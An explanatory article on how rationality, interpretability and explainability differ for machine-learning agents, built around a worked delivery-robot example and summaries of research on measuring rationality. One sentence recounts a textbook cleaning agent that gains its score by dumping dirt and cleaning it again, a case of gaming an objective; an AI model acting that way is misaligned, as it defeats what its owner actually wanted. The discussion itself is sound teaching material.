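# Rationality, interpretability and explainability as separate properties of machine-learning agents

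## The agent and the three properties being compared

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that observes a situation and chooses an action. Many agents are now built with machine learning, so their behaviour comes more from data or trial and error than from instructions a person wrote. People judge such agents on at least three properties. Rationality is how well the agent's actions serve an objective, interpretability is whether anyone can understand how it works, and explainability is whether someone can account for a particular action it took.

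Rationality, interpretability and explainability are separate properties, and how they depend on one another is an open question. One claim is that nobody can understand an agent without first treating it as rational. Another is that a deployed agent's explanations are of little use until someone has shown that it acts well. Both claims are hard to assess while the terms are loosely defined, so definitions and a small example come first.

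### Agents, policies and objectives

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) uses "AI agent" more narrowly, for an AI that can make plans, carry out tasks of several steps and interact with its environment with little or no human oversight. A robot that follows one fixed rule is therefore an agent only in the wider sense, which requires just observation and choice. The wider sense is more useful for comparing the three properties because very simple agents show the differences most clearly.

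An agent's policy is the rule that determines its action in each situation. The rule can be implemented in any way, such as a line of code, a lookup table, a search through possible futures, or a neural network, which is a long calculation whose numbers (its weights) are set during training. Two agents can therefore have the same policy even if they work completely differently inside.

The stated objective is the payoff an observer uses to score the agent's actions. It may differ from what the agent's training rewarded. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023), in *(Ir)rationality in AI*, make this point about large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Such a model can look irrational without failing at its training goal, because people score it by a different measure.

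### The delivery robot

This section uses the example of a robot that carries parcels along a corridor. Before each run, the robot observes whether its battery is high or low and whether the corridor is clear or blocked, then chooses between Go and Recharge. Strictly, the agent is the part of the robot that chooses, and the battery and wheels belong to the situation it faces. The payoffs below are invented for the example.

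| Battery | Corridor | Payoff for Go | Payoff for Recharge | Better action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | Clear | 10 | 7 | Go |
| High | Blocked | 4 | 6 | Recharge |
| Low | Clear | 5 | 8 | Recharge |
| Low | Blocked | 0 | 8 | Recharge |

Going is the better action in only one row, so the best policy is to go when the battery is high and the corridor is clear, and to recharge otherwise. If the four situations are equally common, this policy earns an average of 8 points a run. Going into a blocked corridor wastes 2 points if the battery is high and 8 if it is low.

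For tasks longer than one step, the payoff of the moment is the wrong thing to compare. The right quantity is the action value: the total payoff to expect from taking an action now and acting optimally afterwards. In symbols,

Q\*(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V\*(s′)],

where r(s, a) is the immediate payoff for action a in situation s, s′ is the situation that follows, V\*(s′) is the best total obtainable from there, and E takes the average over whatever might happen next. Qian, Storkey and He (2026), in *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, build their measures of rationality on this quantity, and they set the last term to zero once the task is over. The robot's task is over after one choice, so its action values are simply the numbers in the table.

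A two-step variant shows where the two differ. Suppose the corridor stays clear and the robot makes two choices in a row. Going drains a high battery to low, while recharging keeps it high. Starting from high, Go is worth 10 now plus 8 for recharging next, which is then the best choice, for a total of 18. Recharge is worth 7 now plus 10 for going next, for a total of 17. Go is still the better first choice, but by 1 point instead of 3.

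Training is the phase in which a learning procedure adjusts the policy, and deployment is the phase in which people use the agent. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning closest to the example, the agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and shifts towards the actions that brought higher rewards. The situations it meets in deployment can differ from those it met in training, which is called distribution shift. Qian and colleagues create this shift deliberately by training agents on two small simulated tasks in which a random action sometimes replaces the one the agent chose, then running the agents with the randomness switched off.

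If the delivery robot is trained in a hall with so many chargers that its battery never runs low, only the top two rows of the table occur. A robot that looks only at the corridor gets a perfect score in those rows, but it makes mistakes once it leaves the hall and its battery runs low.

### Three versions of the robot

The rule robot follows a one-line rule: go if the battery is high and the corridor is clear, otherwise recharge. The network robot uses a large neural network and takes the same action as the rule robot in all four situations. The corridor robot also follows a one-line rule: go if the corridor is clear, otherwise recharge.

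Machine learning can produce rules as simple as one line each. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes a list of three rules that an algorithm found in data. The rules use only a person's age and number of past crimes, and they predict whether the person will be arrested again about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use in bail and parole decisions.

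An agent is rational to the degree that it chooses the actions that best serve the stated objective, however it arrives at them. It is interpretable to the degree that a given person can understand how it turns situations into actions. It is explainable to the degree that someone can give a particular audience a true and useful account of its individual actions.

The rule robot and the network robot score equally on rationality because the score depends only on actions, and their actions are identical. The corridor robot scores lower because it sets out when the battery is low and the corridor is clear, collecting 5 points where 8 were available. If the four situations are equally common, it averages 7.25 points instead of 8.

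The robots rank differently on interpretability. Almost anyone can hold either of the one-line rules in mind and work out what the robot will do and why. The network robot's owner can print every weight, but the printout would barely help a reader understand how the network gets from a battery reading to a decision.

Explainability concerns single actions and the people who ask about them. Suppose the battery is low, the corridor is clear, the robot stays at its charger, and a customer asks why a parcel is late. For the rule robot, the answer is that the battery was low and the robot goes only when it is high. That answer is true and complete. An engineer could give the same answer for the network robot, and the customer might be just as satisfied, but nobody has yet checked whether the low battery caused the network's decision. The corridor robot would have gone, because the corridor was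 clear and it checks nothing else. That explains its action well, even though setting out on a low battery was a bad decision.

Whether a robot is a good agent therefore depends on who is judging it. A manager who counts points has no reason to prefer the rule robot to the network robot, and will rank the corridor robot last. An engineer who has to repair and extend the robot may well prefer the corridor robot to the network robot, because its fault is visible on a first reading and adding one condition fixes it. The customer wants a true reason for one late parcel, and doesn't care about the average score or the code.

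### Two kinds of black box

The network robot is what people usually mean by a black box, but the term covers two cases. Somebody may withhold a model's workings, as when a company lets outsiders use its model only through an interface that accepts inputs and returns outputs, or the workings may be visible but people cannot make sense of them. Rudin likewise distinguishes proprietary models from models too complicated for any human to comprehend. *Rationalization for Explainable NLP* (2023) quotes a definition that includes both internals unknown to the observer and internals that are known but uninterpretable. The distinction also applies to agents. *TripleTree* (2020) presents a method for analysing agents purely from their behaviour, for use when theory cannot yet account for the mechanism or when access to it is restricted.

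One way to tell the two conditions apart is to publish the agent's code or weights. If the rule robot sits behind an interface, its owner can make it understandable by publishing one line of code. Publishing the network robot's weights would end the secrecy but would not explain how the robot works. Open-weight models are ordinarily in this position, since anyone can download their parameters but that doesn't explain how they work. Developers are in the same position with their own products. Anthropic has full access to its Claude models and still runs a research team to find out how they work. One of the team's methods is to train Claude to translate its internal activity into readable text.

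*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) distinguishes three degrees of access that auditors can have to a system. Black-box access lets them send the system inputs of their own design and study the outputs. White-box access also lets them see the weights and the activations (the intermediate numbers the network computes on a given input) and train the model further. Grey-box access is anything in between.

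How much access people have to the same agent tends to depend on their role. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) classifies those who investigate an incident by their level of access. The typical white-box investigator is the company that owns the model. A business that deploys someone else's model has grey-box access, mostly to logs, prompts and records of what the agent did. An outside regulator starts with black-box access and depends on the owner's cooperation for anything more.

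*Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) argues that opacity is relative to the observer, because people differ in their training, their cognitive resources and what they want to know. One person may be satisfied with the values of a network's parameters, while another needs an explanation in terms of objects, people or intentions. The description "black box" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies who finds the system opaque, and whether they lack access to its workings or cannot understand them.

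Rudin notes that complexity and secrecy have different consequences. If a complicated model is open to inspection, people at least know which variables it uses and what form the calculation takes. Outsiders may not even be able to query a simple model that its owner keeps secret, and Rudin cites evidence that COMPAS is such a model. Some models are both secret and complicated. Owners have a commercial incentive to complicate a secret model, because outsiders could easily reverse-engineer a very simple one.

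An outsider with black-box access to the delivery robot, who can present it with situations and watch what it does, needs four trials to write down its entire policy. The rule robot and the network robot give the same four results, so no further trial of this kind will distinguish them. The one-line rule would make an excellent replacement for the network, but the trials don't show whether it describes what happens inside the network, which could reach the same four answers by some other route. Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box*, warns researchers against confusing two projects, building a transparent agent and interpreting an opaque one. Treating the rule as a description of the network because their outputs match would be an example of that confusion.

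### One sense for each word

None of the three words has a settled meaning in the literature. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports interviews with 15 people from industry and academia, 7 of whom treated "explainability" and "interpretability" as interchangeable. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, finds three positions among researchers. Some hold that interpretability is a precondition of explainability, some that explainable models are automatically interpretable but not the reverse, and some that the words are synonyms. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) records a common usage in which interpretability is a person's ability to understand a model's logic and explainability is the set of techniques that help people do so.

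The confusion matters to buyers. A supplier who advertises the network robot as "interpretable" might mean that people understand how it decides, or only that an add-on tool prints a plausible sentence after each decision, and a buyer would pay very different prices for the two.

From here on, each word keeps the sense it had in the comparison of the three robots. This is a convention, not a claim about what the words ought to mean. Bengio and colleagues take the same approach to their own glossary, noting that other authors use non-equivalent definitions. The definitions of interpretability and explainability used here both refer to a person, consistent with Zhong's working definitions, which are relative to an observer. The definition of rationality refers only to actions and an objective, and it is also one of several in use. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi find no unified definition of a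 rational agent in AI, where "rational" can mean deciding as a human would, reaching the best outcome, or reaching a good one in the shortest time.

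## What it means for an agent to be rational

When people disagree about whether an agent is rational, often one is asking about how it acts and the other about how it thinks. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi start from a scheme by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who classify the aims of AI by whether they concern reasoning or behaviour, and by whether the standard is human or ideal. Under the ideal standard, an agent can be rational in its thinking or in its actions.

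Rational thinking follows the laws of logic from premises to conclusions. Engineers find this standard difficult to build to because messy problems are hard to state formally and a correct chain of inference can use up all the computer's time and memory. Rational action requires only the best outcome, or the best outcome one could expect, and correct inference is just one way to achieve it. The rule robot does no reasoning beyond checking its battery and its corridor, yet it takes the better action in every row of the payoff table.

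The definition used to compare the three robots describes output rationality, since it covers only their actions. An agent has process rationality if it reaches its actions by sound reasoning from its beliefs and goals. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi find that work on AI usually concentrates on output rationality, which is also easier to assess because people can observe behaviour.

Economists call people rational if their preferences are consistent and they maximise utility, a measure of how much they value each outcome. Philosophers put more weight on whether beliefs are justified. Some psychologists treat people's regular departures from logic and probability as irrational, while others argue that these habits make sense for a mind with limited knowledge and attention.

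*Normative and Descriptive Rationality* (2018) rejects the output sense of rationality. Utilitarians already judge conduct by how much utility it produces. If rational conduct is also whatever produces the most utility, then on their view conduct is rational exactly when it is ethical. The paper therefore proposes calling utility-maximising agents "ethical" and keeping "rational" for something broader.

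This argument works only if utility means the moral good. The delivery robot's objective is points, so if it earned the most points by parking across a fire exit, it would be rational by that objective but not ethical. The paper's other complaint is harder to dismiss, and it is the main objection to calling a black-box agent rational. In ordinary speech, a rational person acts for reasons, but an agent can maximize its payoff without having any.

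### Objective, information and computing power

Even in the output sense, an agent is rational only relative to an objective. Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describe a cleaning agent scored by how much dirt it picks up. A clever agent would bring in a load of dirt every morning and clean it up again, which is rational by that score although its owner presumably wanted a clean floor. Changing the delivery robot's scoring can also change which of its actions are rational. If every trip were worth four points more, setting out on a low battery through a clear corridor would earn 9 points against 8 for recharging, so the corridor robot's choice would be rational instead of a mistake.

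Whether an action is rational also depends on what the agent could know. Suppose the battery is low and the corridor is clear, but a faulty sensor reads "high". The rule robot goes, because going is the better action with a high battery. It earns 5 points, but recharging would have earned 8.

The textbook definition, as given in lecture slides from Simon Fraser University, is that a rational agent selects the action it can expect to score best, given the evidence of its senses and its built-in knowledge. Russell and Norvig illustrate this with someone who crosses a street and is hit by a door falling from an aircraft. Crossing was still rational, because it usually succeeds and nobody could have foreseen the door.

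Whether the robot should act on a "high" sensor reading depends on how likely the reading is to be correct. If that probability is p, going through a clear corridor is worth 10p + 5(1 − p) points on average, and recharging is worth 7p + 8(1 − p). Going is better whenever p is above one half. With a sensor that is right nine times in ten, going is worth 9.5 points and recharging 7.1, so the robot that goes has chosen well, even if the reading turns out to be wrong and it earns 3 points less than it would have by recharging.

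Computing power matters because choosing takes time. An essay on the website Edge gives the example of deciding to pull a pedestrian out of the path of a car. The decision is of little use if it takes more than a few seconds.

### Standards for agents that need time to think

Standards of rationality differ in how they treat computation. The strictest is perfect rationality, the classical notion in economics and philosophy. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, define a perfectly rational agent as one that acts at every instant to maximise its expected utility, given the information it has acquired. The agent does not need to know everything, because expected utility depends on its own beliefs. But it must choose without delay, and choosing requires computation, so no such agent exists outside trivial environments.

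An agent is calculatively rational if it eventually returns the choice that would have been right when it started deliberating, however long that takes. Russell and Subramanian point out that a chess program could meet this standard while taking 10⁵⁰ times too long over a move. A delivery robot could meet it by simulating every way the afternoon could go before correctly concluding that it should go. If someone left a trolley in the corridor during that time, the robot would earn 4 points instead of 6 with a high battery.

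The economist Herbert Simon introduced the idea of bounded rationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes his aim as replacing the perfectly rational person of economic theory with one who has realistic access to information and capacity for computation. Simon's best-known proposal is satisficing, which means setting an aspiration level and taking the first option that reaches it. If the delivery robot evaluates recharging first and has an aspiration level of 6 points, it recharges every time and never delivers a parcel, because recharging always earns at least 6. It averages 7.25 points when the four situations are equally common, compared with 8 for the best policy.

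An agent is bounded-optimal if it runs the program that performs best in its environment, out of all the programs its hardware can run. Suppose the robot's chip can check only one reading. The best program it can run is "go if the battery is high", which averages 7.5 points. "Go if the corridor is clear" and "always recharge" each average 7.25. The best program still makes a mistake whenever the battery is high and the corridor is blocked, losing 2 points each time. The robot is bounded-optimal despite this, because avoiding the mistake would require a chip that reads both sensors.

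Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi give the four standards above as Russell's list, but Russell and Subramanian include metalevel rationality instead of bounded rationality. A metalevel-rational agent finds the best combination of thinking and acting for each decision. However, working out how much to think also takes thought, and is often harder than the original problem. Russell and Subramanian prefer bounded optimality for this reason, and because it applies to programs, which designers control. They show how to construct provably bounded-optimal agents for a simple class of machines, using an automated mail-sorting facility as an example. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi acknowledge that the standard is difficult to reach for more complex agents.

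### Measuring how far a trained agent falls short

None of these standards alone quantifies how rational a particular trained agent is. In a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Qian and colleagues define a measure for reinforcement learning. They start from the action value introduced earlier, the total payoff expected from an action if all later choices are optimal. They compute it separately for the training environment and the deployment environment, where people use the agent, and mark the deployment version with a dagger (†).

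An action is perfectly rational if no other action available in that situation has a higher value in deployment. Call this action a°. If the agent takes action a in situation s instead, its rational value loss is

loss(s, a) = Q\*†(s, a°) − Q\*†(s, a).

The loss is zero for a perfectly rational action. The paper's abstract also requires a rational action to maximise value "in the steepest direction", but the formal definition does not include this condition.

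A task can have many steps, so the next quantity adds up the losses over a whole run. For a policy π and a task of H steps, the expected rational value risk is

R(π) = Σₕ E[Q\*†ₕ(sₕ, aₕ°) − Q\*†ₕ(sₕ, aₕ)],

where h runs from 1 to H and E is the average over the situations the agent meets at step h in deployment. Developers usually cannot compute this before they release an agent, because they do not know exactly what it will meet. They can compute a counterpart from the T episodes, or complete runs, that the agent went through in training. This is the empirical rational value risk:

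R̂(π) = (1/T) Σₜ Σₕ [Q\*ₕ(sₕᵗ, aₕ°) − Q\*ₕ(sₕᵗ, aₕ)].

Here sₕᵗ is the situation at step h of episode t, the action values come from the training environment, and a° is the best action by those values. The rational risk gap is the difference between the two risks, |R(π) − R̂(π)|. It measures how far the agent's losses in training are from its losses in use.

The corridor robot's only mistake is to set out on a low battery when the corridor is clear, which loses it 3 points. If the four situations were equally common in training, its empirical risk is 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. Suppose that in deployment the low-and-clear situation rises to 70% of runs and the others fall to 10% each. Its expected risk is then 3 × 0.7 = 2.1. The gap of 1.35 arises because the robot follows the same policy but meets the low-and-clear situation more often.

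Qian and colleagues trace the gap to two sources. The extrinsic part comes from differences between the training and deployment environments. The intrinsic part comes from learning itself, because an agent sees a limited number of episodes and its policy keeps changing while it gathers them. In the robot's case, the 1.35 points are all extrinsic, provided the training runs contained the four situations in equal numbers. If there were only 20 training runs and the low-and-clear situation came up 3 times rather than 5, the empirical risk would be 0.45 and the gap 1.65, with 1.35 due to the change of environment and 0.30 due to chance variation in the sample.

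### The bound on the gap

The paper's main theorem limits how large the gap can be. With probability at least 1 − δ,

|R(π) − R̂(π)| ≤ 2LₛH·W₁(p₀†, p₀) + 2H²Lₛ(Lₚ + 1)·W₁(p†, p) + 2L_ΠH·√(2 log|A|) + 4 Σₕ Cₕ + 6H²·√(log(4H/δ) / 2T).

These constants come from the proof in the appendix. The theorem in the body of the paper omits the 2 inside the third term's square root and the 4 inside the last logarithm.

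| Symbol | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| H | Number of steps in an episode |
| T | Number of training episodes |
| \|A\| | Number of actions the agent can choose from |
| δ | Allowed probability that the bound fails |
| p₀, p₀† | Probabilities of the starting situations in training and in deployment |
| p, p† | Probabilities of each next situation, given the present one and the action, in training and in deployment |
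| W₁ | Distance between two sets of probabilities (the 1-Wasserstein distance) |
| Lₛ | The most that action values can change per unit of distance between situations |
| Lₚ | How strongly a change in p alters the situations the agent reaches |
| L_Π | How strongly a change of policy alters the situations the agent reaches |
| Cₕ | Flexibility of the set of possible value functions at step h (the empirical Rademacher complexity) |

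The 1-Wasserstein distance compares two probability distributions as if they were piles of sand. It is the least average distance one would have to carry the sand to turn one pile into the other. For p and p†, the theorem uses the largest such distance over all situations and actions. Rademacher complexity measures how closely a set of functions can match random plus and minus signs attached to the training situations. A set that matches random signs well can also fit chance patterns in the training data.

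The first two terms limit the extrinsic part of the gap, and the last three limit the intrinsic part. Each part is counted twice because a loss compares two action values, and a change of environment or a poor sample can distort both. The proof assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that training episodes are independent, and that no single update changes the policy by more than an amount that shrinks as the number of episodes grows.

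The bound is very loose for the corridor robot. Dividing the payoffs by ten puts them between 0 and 1. If any two different situations count as one unit apart, Lₛ is 1, because going is worth 1 in the best situation and 0 in the worst. The shift moves 45% of the probability, so W₁(p₀†, p₀) is 0.45. With H = 1, the first term alone is 2 × 1 × 1 × 0.45 = 0.9, or 9 points on the robot's original scale. The true gap is 1.35 points, and the worst possible mistake in a single run loses only 8 points. The H² factors make the bound even looser in longer tasks.

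The last term shrinks towards zero as the training length T grows, but 2L_ΠH·√(2 log|A|) doesn't depend on T, so it remains however long the agent trains. It arises because the agent begins training with random choices, so its early episodes contain situations that its final policy might rarely reach. Even with unlimited training in an environment identical to deployment, the bound would therefore stay above zero unless the policy has no influence on the situations the agent meets. The actual gap might still fall to zero, since the theorem gives only an upper limit.

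Qian and colleagues also state the same limit for the expected risk itself. This follows from the limit on the gap only if the agent's training loss is zero, because the expected risk can be as large as the training loss plus the gap.

### The experiments

The theory suggests that regularisation and domain randomisation should narrow the gap, while larger differences between training and deployment should widen it. Regularisation techniques keep a network's calculation simple during training. The paper tests three of them: layer normalisation, weight normalisation and L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights. Domain randomisation varies the training environment at random.

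Qian and colleagues tested these predictions in two simulated tasks, using deep Q-networks, which are neural networks that learn to estimate action values. In Taxi, which has 500 possible situations, the agent drives around a grid to pick up a passenger and drop them off. In Cliff Walking, it crosses a grid of 48 squares to reach a goal, with a penalty of 100 for falling off the cliff. Both tasks are small enough to compute every true action value exactly by working backwards from the last step.

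Random actions replaced some of the agent's own only during training. The replacement rate was 25% in the tests of regularisation and domain randomisation, and 0, 10, 30, 50 or 70% in the test of environment shifts. Each result is an average over five runs with different random seeds.

The artificial shift makes sense as a test of rationality. An agent that often slips does well to stay away from the cliff, but once it stops slipping, the same caution makes its route needlessly long. These experiments move from a messy world to a tidy one, whereas developers who train in simulators more often worry about the reverse.

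Qian and colleagues report that the results are in "full agreement" with their predictions. The gap widened as the random-action rate rose. Domain randomisation narrowed it in both tasks, especially Cliff Walking. Among the other techniques, layer normalisation worked better in Taxi and weight normalisation in Cliff Walking. The most detailed figures are for L2 regularisation:

| L2 strength | Gap in Taxi | Gap in Cliff Walking |
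| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 35.34 ± 22.91 | 206.67 ± 26.50 |
| 0.001 | 15.06 ± 5.71 | 150.13 ± 18.08 |
| 0.0001 | 17.24 ± 5.66 | 204.48 ± 24.52 |
| 0.00001 | 26.95 ± 25.04 | 167.81 ± 12.83 |
| 0.000001 | 19.31 ± 6.79 | 206.66 ± 46.32 |
| 0.0000001 | 16.16 ± 5.55 | 162.72 ± 16.84 |

All ten regularised averages are below the unregularised ones, as predicted, but the evidence is weaker than "full agreement" suggests. At a regularisation strength of 0.001, the Taxi gap falls by about 20, which is less than the spread of 23 among the unregularised runs. If the ± figures are standard deviations over five runs, as they are in the paper's graphs, this fall is about 1.9 standard errors, which is only suggestive. The fall in Cliff Walking is about 3.9 standard errors, which is much more convincing.

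Some regularisation strengths barely helped. In Cliff Walking, a strength of 0.0001 narrowed the gap by about 2, and 0.000001 narrowed it by 0.01. Stronger regularisation also showed no sign of helping more. The weakest penalty, 10,000 times smaller than the strongest, did almost as well in both tasks. If regularisation works by restricting the functions the network can learn, as the theory proposes, a stronger penalty should generally have a larger effect. The results fit the prediction that regularisation helps but give little support to the theory's explanation of why.

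In the same experiments, the gap and the reward did not always change together. In Cliff Walking, a strength of 0.000001 raised the average reward from −96.34 to −41.84 without changing the gap. The correlation coefficients between gap and reward run from −0.32 to −0.56, which the paper describes as strongly negative. Even the strongest correlation leaves more than two thirds of the variation unexplained.

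The widening gap under environment shifts comes from computing the expected risk over the situations the agent itself reaches. The code that Qian and colleagues published can also compute it over the situations an optimal agent would reach. For that version, the paper's appendix reports a "negative correlation" with environment shifts and describes this as consistent with the main results. Taken literally, this is the opposite of the prediction, but it may be a wording error. If it isn't, whether the third prediction holds depends on which agent's situations are used in the average.

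### What the measure leaves out

An agent can have a small gap without being rational, so the gap is informative only alongside the risks themselves. A version of the delivery robot that always goes would lose 3.25 points a run when the four situations are equally common and 3.1 in the shifted mix, a gap of only 0.15. The corridor robot's gap is nine times as large, yet it is the better robot in both settings. In the Cliff Walking experiments, the gap averaged over an optimal agent's situations was also small early in training, when the agents kept falling off the cliff and ending their episodes almost at once. It grew as they learned to stay on the path.

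Computing those risks requires the true action values. Qian and colleagues had them because their tasks are tiny, and they acknowledge that the calculation is generally intractable in larger ones. They partly address this by extending the bound to estimated values. If the estimates of the training values are never off by more than ε, the bound grows by 2Hε, but ε is hard to determine without the true values. Similarly, if the objective changes and the deployment reward for any action differs from the training reward by at most φ, the bound grows by H(H + 1)φ.

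The measure is also limited to judging one move at a time. Qian and colleagues call this a "local and immediate" perspective and leave long-term strategy outside their scope. The description is slightly misleading, because an action value already includes the future. The losses summed over the agent's own path in deployment equal the difference between the best achievable total reward and the total the agent can expect, which researchers have long called regret. So the expected risk is a familiar quantity, and the newer contribution is the comparison between training and deployment.

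Judging an agent move by move can put the blame on the wrong move. In the two-step variant where the corridor stays clear and the battery starts high, the best plan is to go and then recharge, for 18 points. The corridor robot goes twice and earns 10 + 5 = 15. The measure assigns no loss to its first move and a loss of 3 to its second. Yet if the robot had recharged first, it would have had a high battery for the second trip and earned 7 + 10 = 17. Recharging first is the better opening for a robot that will always go through a clear corridor, but the measure counts it as a loss of 1 because action values assume that all later choices are optimal.

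Exploration raises the same difficulty. Reinforcement-learning agents often take random actions to discover which ones earn rewards, and Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi list this among behaviours that look irrational but can lead to the best result over time. A robot that sets out once on a low battery to find out what happens loses 3 points on that run. The measure counts only this loss, even if what the robot learns improves its next thousand runs enough to make the loss worthwhile.

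### Judging by results or by consistency

Rational value loss uses the true situation and the true payoffs, so the robot misled by its faulty sensor loses 3 points and its action counts as irrational. The same action is rational by Russell and Norvig's definition. This disagreement affects much of what Qian and colleagues call the extrinsic gap. In the hall full of chargers, the corridor robot has no evidence that the battery matters. Once it leaves, its mistakes may be due more to missing experience than to any failure to use the experience it had.

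Qian and colleagues recognise that an agent can be rational relative to its own beliefs while its actions are objectively poor. They choose an objective, behavioural measure of rationality for two reasons. First, the training of modern systems such as large language models is vast and mostly opaque, so examining their internals could be intractable. Second, agents affect people through their actions, so measuring behaviour is a more direct way to understand those effects.

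The second reason is a good one for a manager deciding whether to keep a robot in service, since the points are lost whatever the cause. It is less helpful to an engineer who wants to know what to fix, because a bad sensor and a bad rule can produce the same loss of 3.

For agents built on language models there is often no table of true values to compare with. Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Rationality in Language and Multimodal Agents*, take a different approach, based on research into human decisions. They list four axioms that they consider necessary, though not sufficient, for a rational agent:

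- Information grounding: the agent bases its decisions on facts and on what it perceives, and does not make things up.
- Logical consistency: it avoids contradicting itself, and it reaches the same decision when the same problem comes in an equivalent form.
- Invariance from irrelevant context: details that have no bearing on the problem do not sway it.
- Orderability of preference: it can rank its options in the current situation and choose the one it ranks highest.

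Suppose a language model reads messages about the battery and the corridor and decides when the delivery robot goes. If it answers "recharge" to "the battery is low" and "go" to "the battery is nearly empty", it breaks the second axiom. If it changes its answer when the message mentions the colour of the parcel, it breaks the third. A tester can find both faults by comparing the model's answers with each other, without knowing what any action is worth.

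An agent can satisfy the axioms and still do badly on the loss measure. The robot that always goes never contradicts itself, ignores the colour of parcels and could have a definite ranking with going at the top. It still loses 3.25 points a run, so passing such tests is not sufficient. Conversely, a language model might invent a report of a blocked corridor and recharge because of it. This breaks the first axiom, but if the battery happens to be low, recharging is the best action and the loss is zero.

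Grounding and consistency therefore bring back part of the process sense of rationality. Jiang and colleagues also survey two remedies that recall Simon's idea of bounded rationality: letting a language model retrieve documents and letting it use tools such as calculators. Both extend the limit on how much information the model can hold in its weights. However, Jiang and colleagues find that the field still lacks adequate benchmarks and metrics for the rationality of the resulting agents.

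## What it means for an agent to be interpretable

Interpretability is the degree to which a given person can understand how an agent turns situations into actions. It is separate from rationality, which an observer who knows what each action is worth can score without knowing how the agent works. Researchers and standards bodies also define interpretability in several other ways, and the same robot can be interpretable under one definition but not under another.

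### Rival definitions

Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim give one of the broadest definitions in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), where interpretability is the ability to explain something, or present it in understandable terms, to a human. *Explainable Machine Learning for Scientific Insights and Discoveries* (2019) uses similar wording and allows the presentation to be a proxy, meaning a simpler model that approximates the complicated one's predictions. On this reading, the network robot could become interpretable if someone wrote a readable summary of its behaviour.

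Zachary Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) separates understanding how a model works, which Lipton calls transparency, from explanations that people obtain after the fact. Transparency comes at three levels:

- Simulatability: a person can take in the whole model at once and work out its output by hand.
- Decomposability: each input, weight and step of the calculation has a meaning that a person can grasp.
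- Algorithmic transparency: people understand the algorithm that trained the model.

The rule robot is simulatable and decomposable. The network robot is not simulatable, and it is decomposable only if someone can say what its individual weights do.

Later authors have changed the third level. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) applies it to the procedure a model follows from input to output. The paper's example is a classifier that finds the most similar known case and copies its label. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) likewise requires the mathematical process from input to output to be fully open. A network with published weights arguably meets this requirement, since anyone can inspect its arithmetic. It fails Lipton's version, because nobody can guarantee in advance what training a large network will produce.

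Researchers also disagree about how the levels relate. According to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. Vijayaraghavan and Badea (2023), in *Minimum Levels of Interpretability for Artificial Moral Agents*, hold roughly the reverse, that complete decomposability includes simulatability. Neither claim is true in general. Suppose a robot goes whenever x₇, an obscure blend of sensor readings, is below 0.3. This robot is simulatable but not decomposable, because anyone can work out its action from x₇ but nobody can say what x₇ means. A robot with 50,000 plain rules has the opposite problem, because each rule is clear but no person could keep track of them all.

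The *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses the words differently again. It defines explainability as a representation of the mechanisms underlying a system's operation, and interpretability as the meaning of the system's output in the context of what its designers built it to do. NIST's "explainability" is therefore close to what Lipton calls transparency. If the network robot's display reads "Recharging, parcel delayed", its output is interpretable in NIST's sense even though nobody understands the network. The output of a rule robot that only blinks an unlabelled light would not be interpretable in this sense.

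Woodgate, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Framing Transparency, Interpretability, and Explainability for Multi-Agent Systems*, treat interpretability as a relation between an observer, some observations and an object. The object is interpretable to the extent that the observations reduce the observer's uncertainty about it or improve the observer's predictions. They focus mainly on groups of agents and people who have to coordinate, where each member often needs only a good prediction of what the others will do.

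An observer who knows nothing about the delivery robot might consider Go and Recharge equally likely in each situation, which is one bit of uncertainty per situation. The four trials that reveal the robot's whole policy remove all of that uncertainty, so a black box can be perfectly interpretable in this sense if its actions are predictable. This is true only if the "object" is the robot's next action and not the calculation inside it.

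| Definition | Rule robot | Network robot with published weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simulatability | Passes | Fails |
| Decomposability | Passes | Fails, unless someone works out what its parts do |
| Open procedure from input to output | Passes | Arguably passes |
| NIST's interpretability | Passes if its signals are clear | Passes if its signals are clear |
| Better prediction of the next action | Passes | Passes |

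### Why prediction is not enough

The sense used here is closest to Lipton's first two levels, and is preferred because it bears on whether people can predict what a robot will do in a situation nobody has tried. Suppose the battery sensor breaks and returns no reading. The rule robot goes only if the battery reads high, so anyone who knows the rule can tell that it will recharge. Someone who has only seen the network robot act correctly in all four ordinary situations has no basis for predicting what it will do when the sensor breaks.

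If we defined interpretability as successful prediction, the two robots would get the same score and we would have no word for this difference. Interpretability would also depend only on behaviour, as output rationality does, so any two robots that act the same way would be equally interpretable.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *AI Agent Behavioral Science*, defend the view that interpretability is a property of behaviour in context. They argue that a large model's behaviour has become hard to trace to particular components, and that much of what an agent does depends on its memory, its tools and its history with other agents. This is a good reason to watch agents at work, since nobody could learn from the weights alone what a robot will do after a week of conversations with customers. But it doesn't show that watching an agent gives the same understanding as knowing its mechanism,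 and Zhang and colleagues call their approach a complement to the study of models.

### A relation between an implementation and a person

Two robots that act identically can differ in interpretability, because interpretability depends on how well a person can understand the implementation, which is the code or network that carries out the policy. Even a short program can obscure the delivery robot's policy if its variables have meaningless names and some of its steps cancel out.

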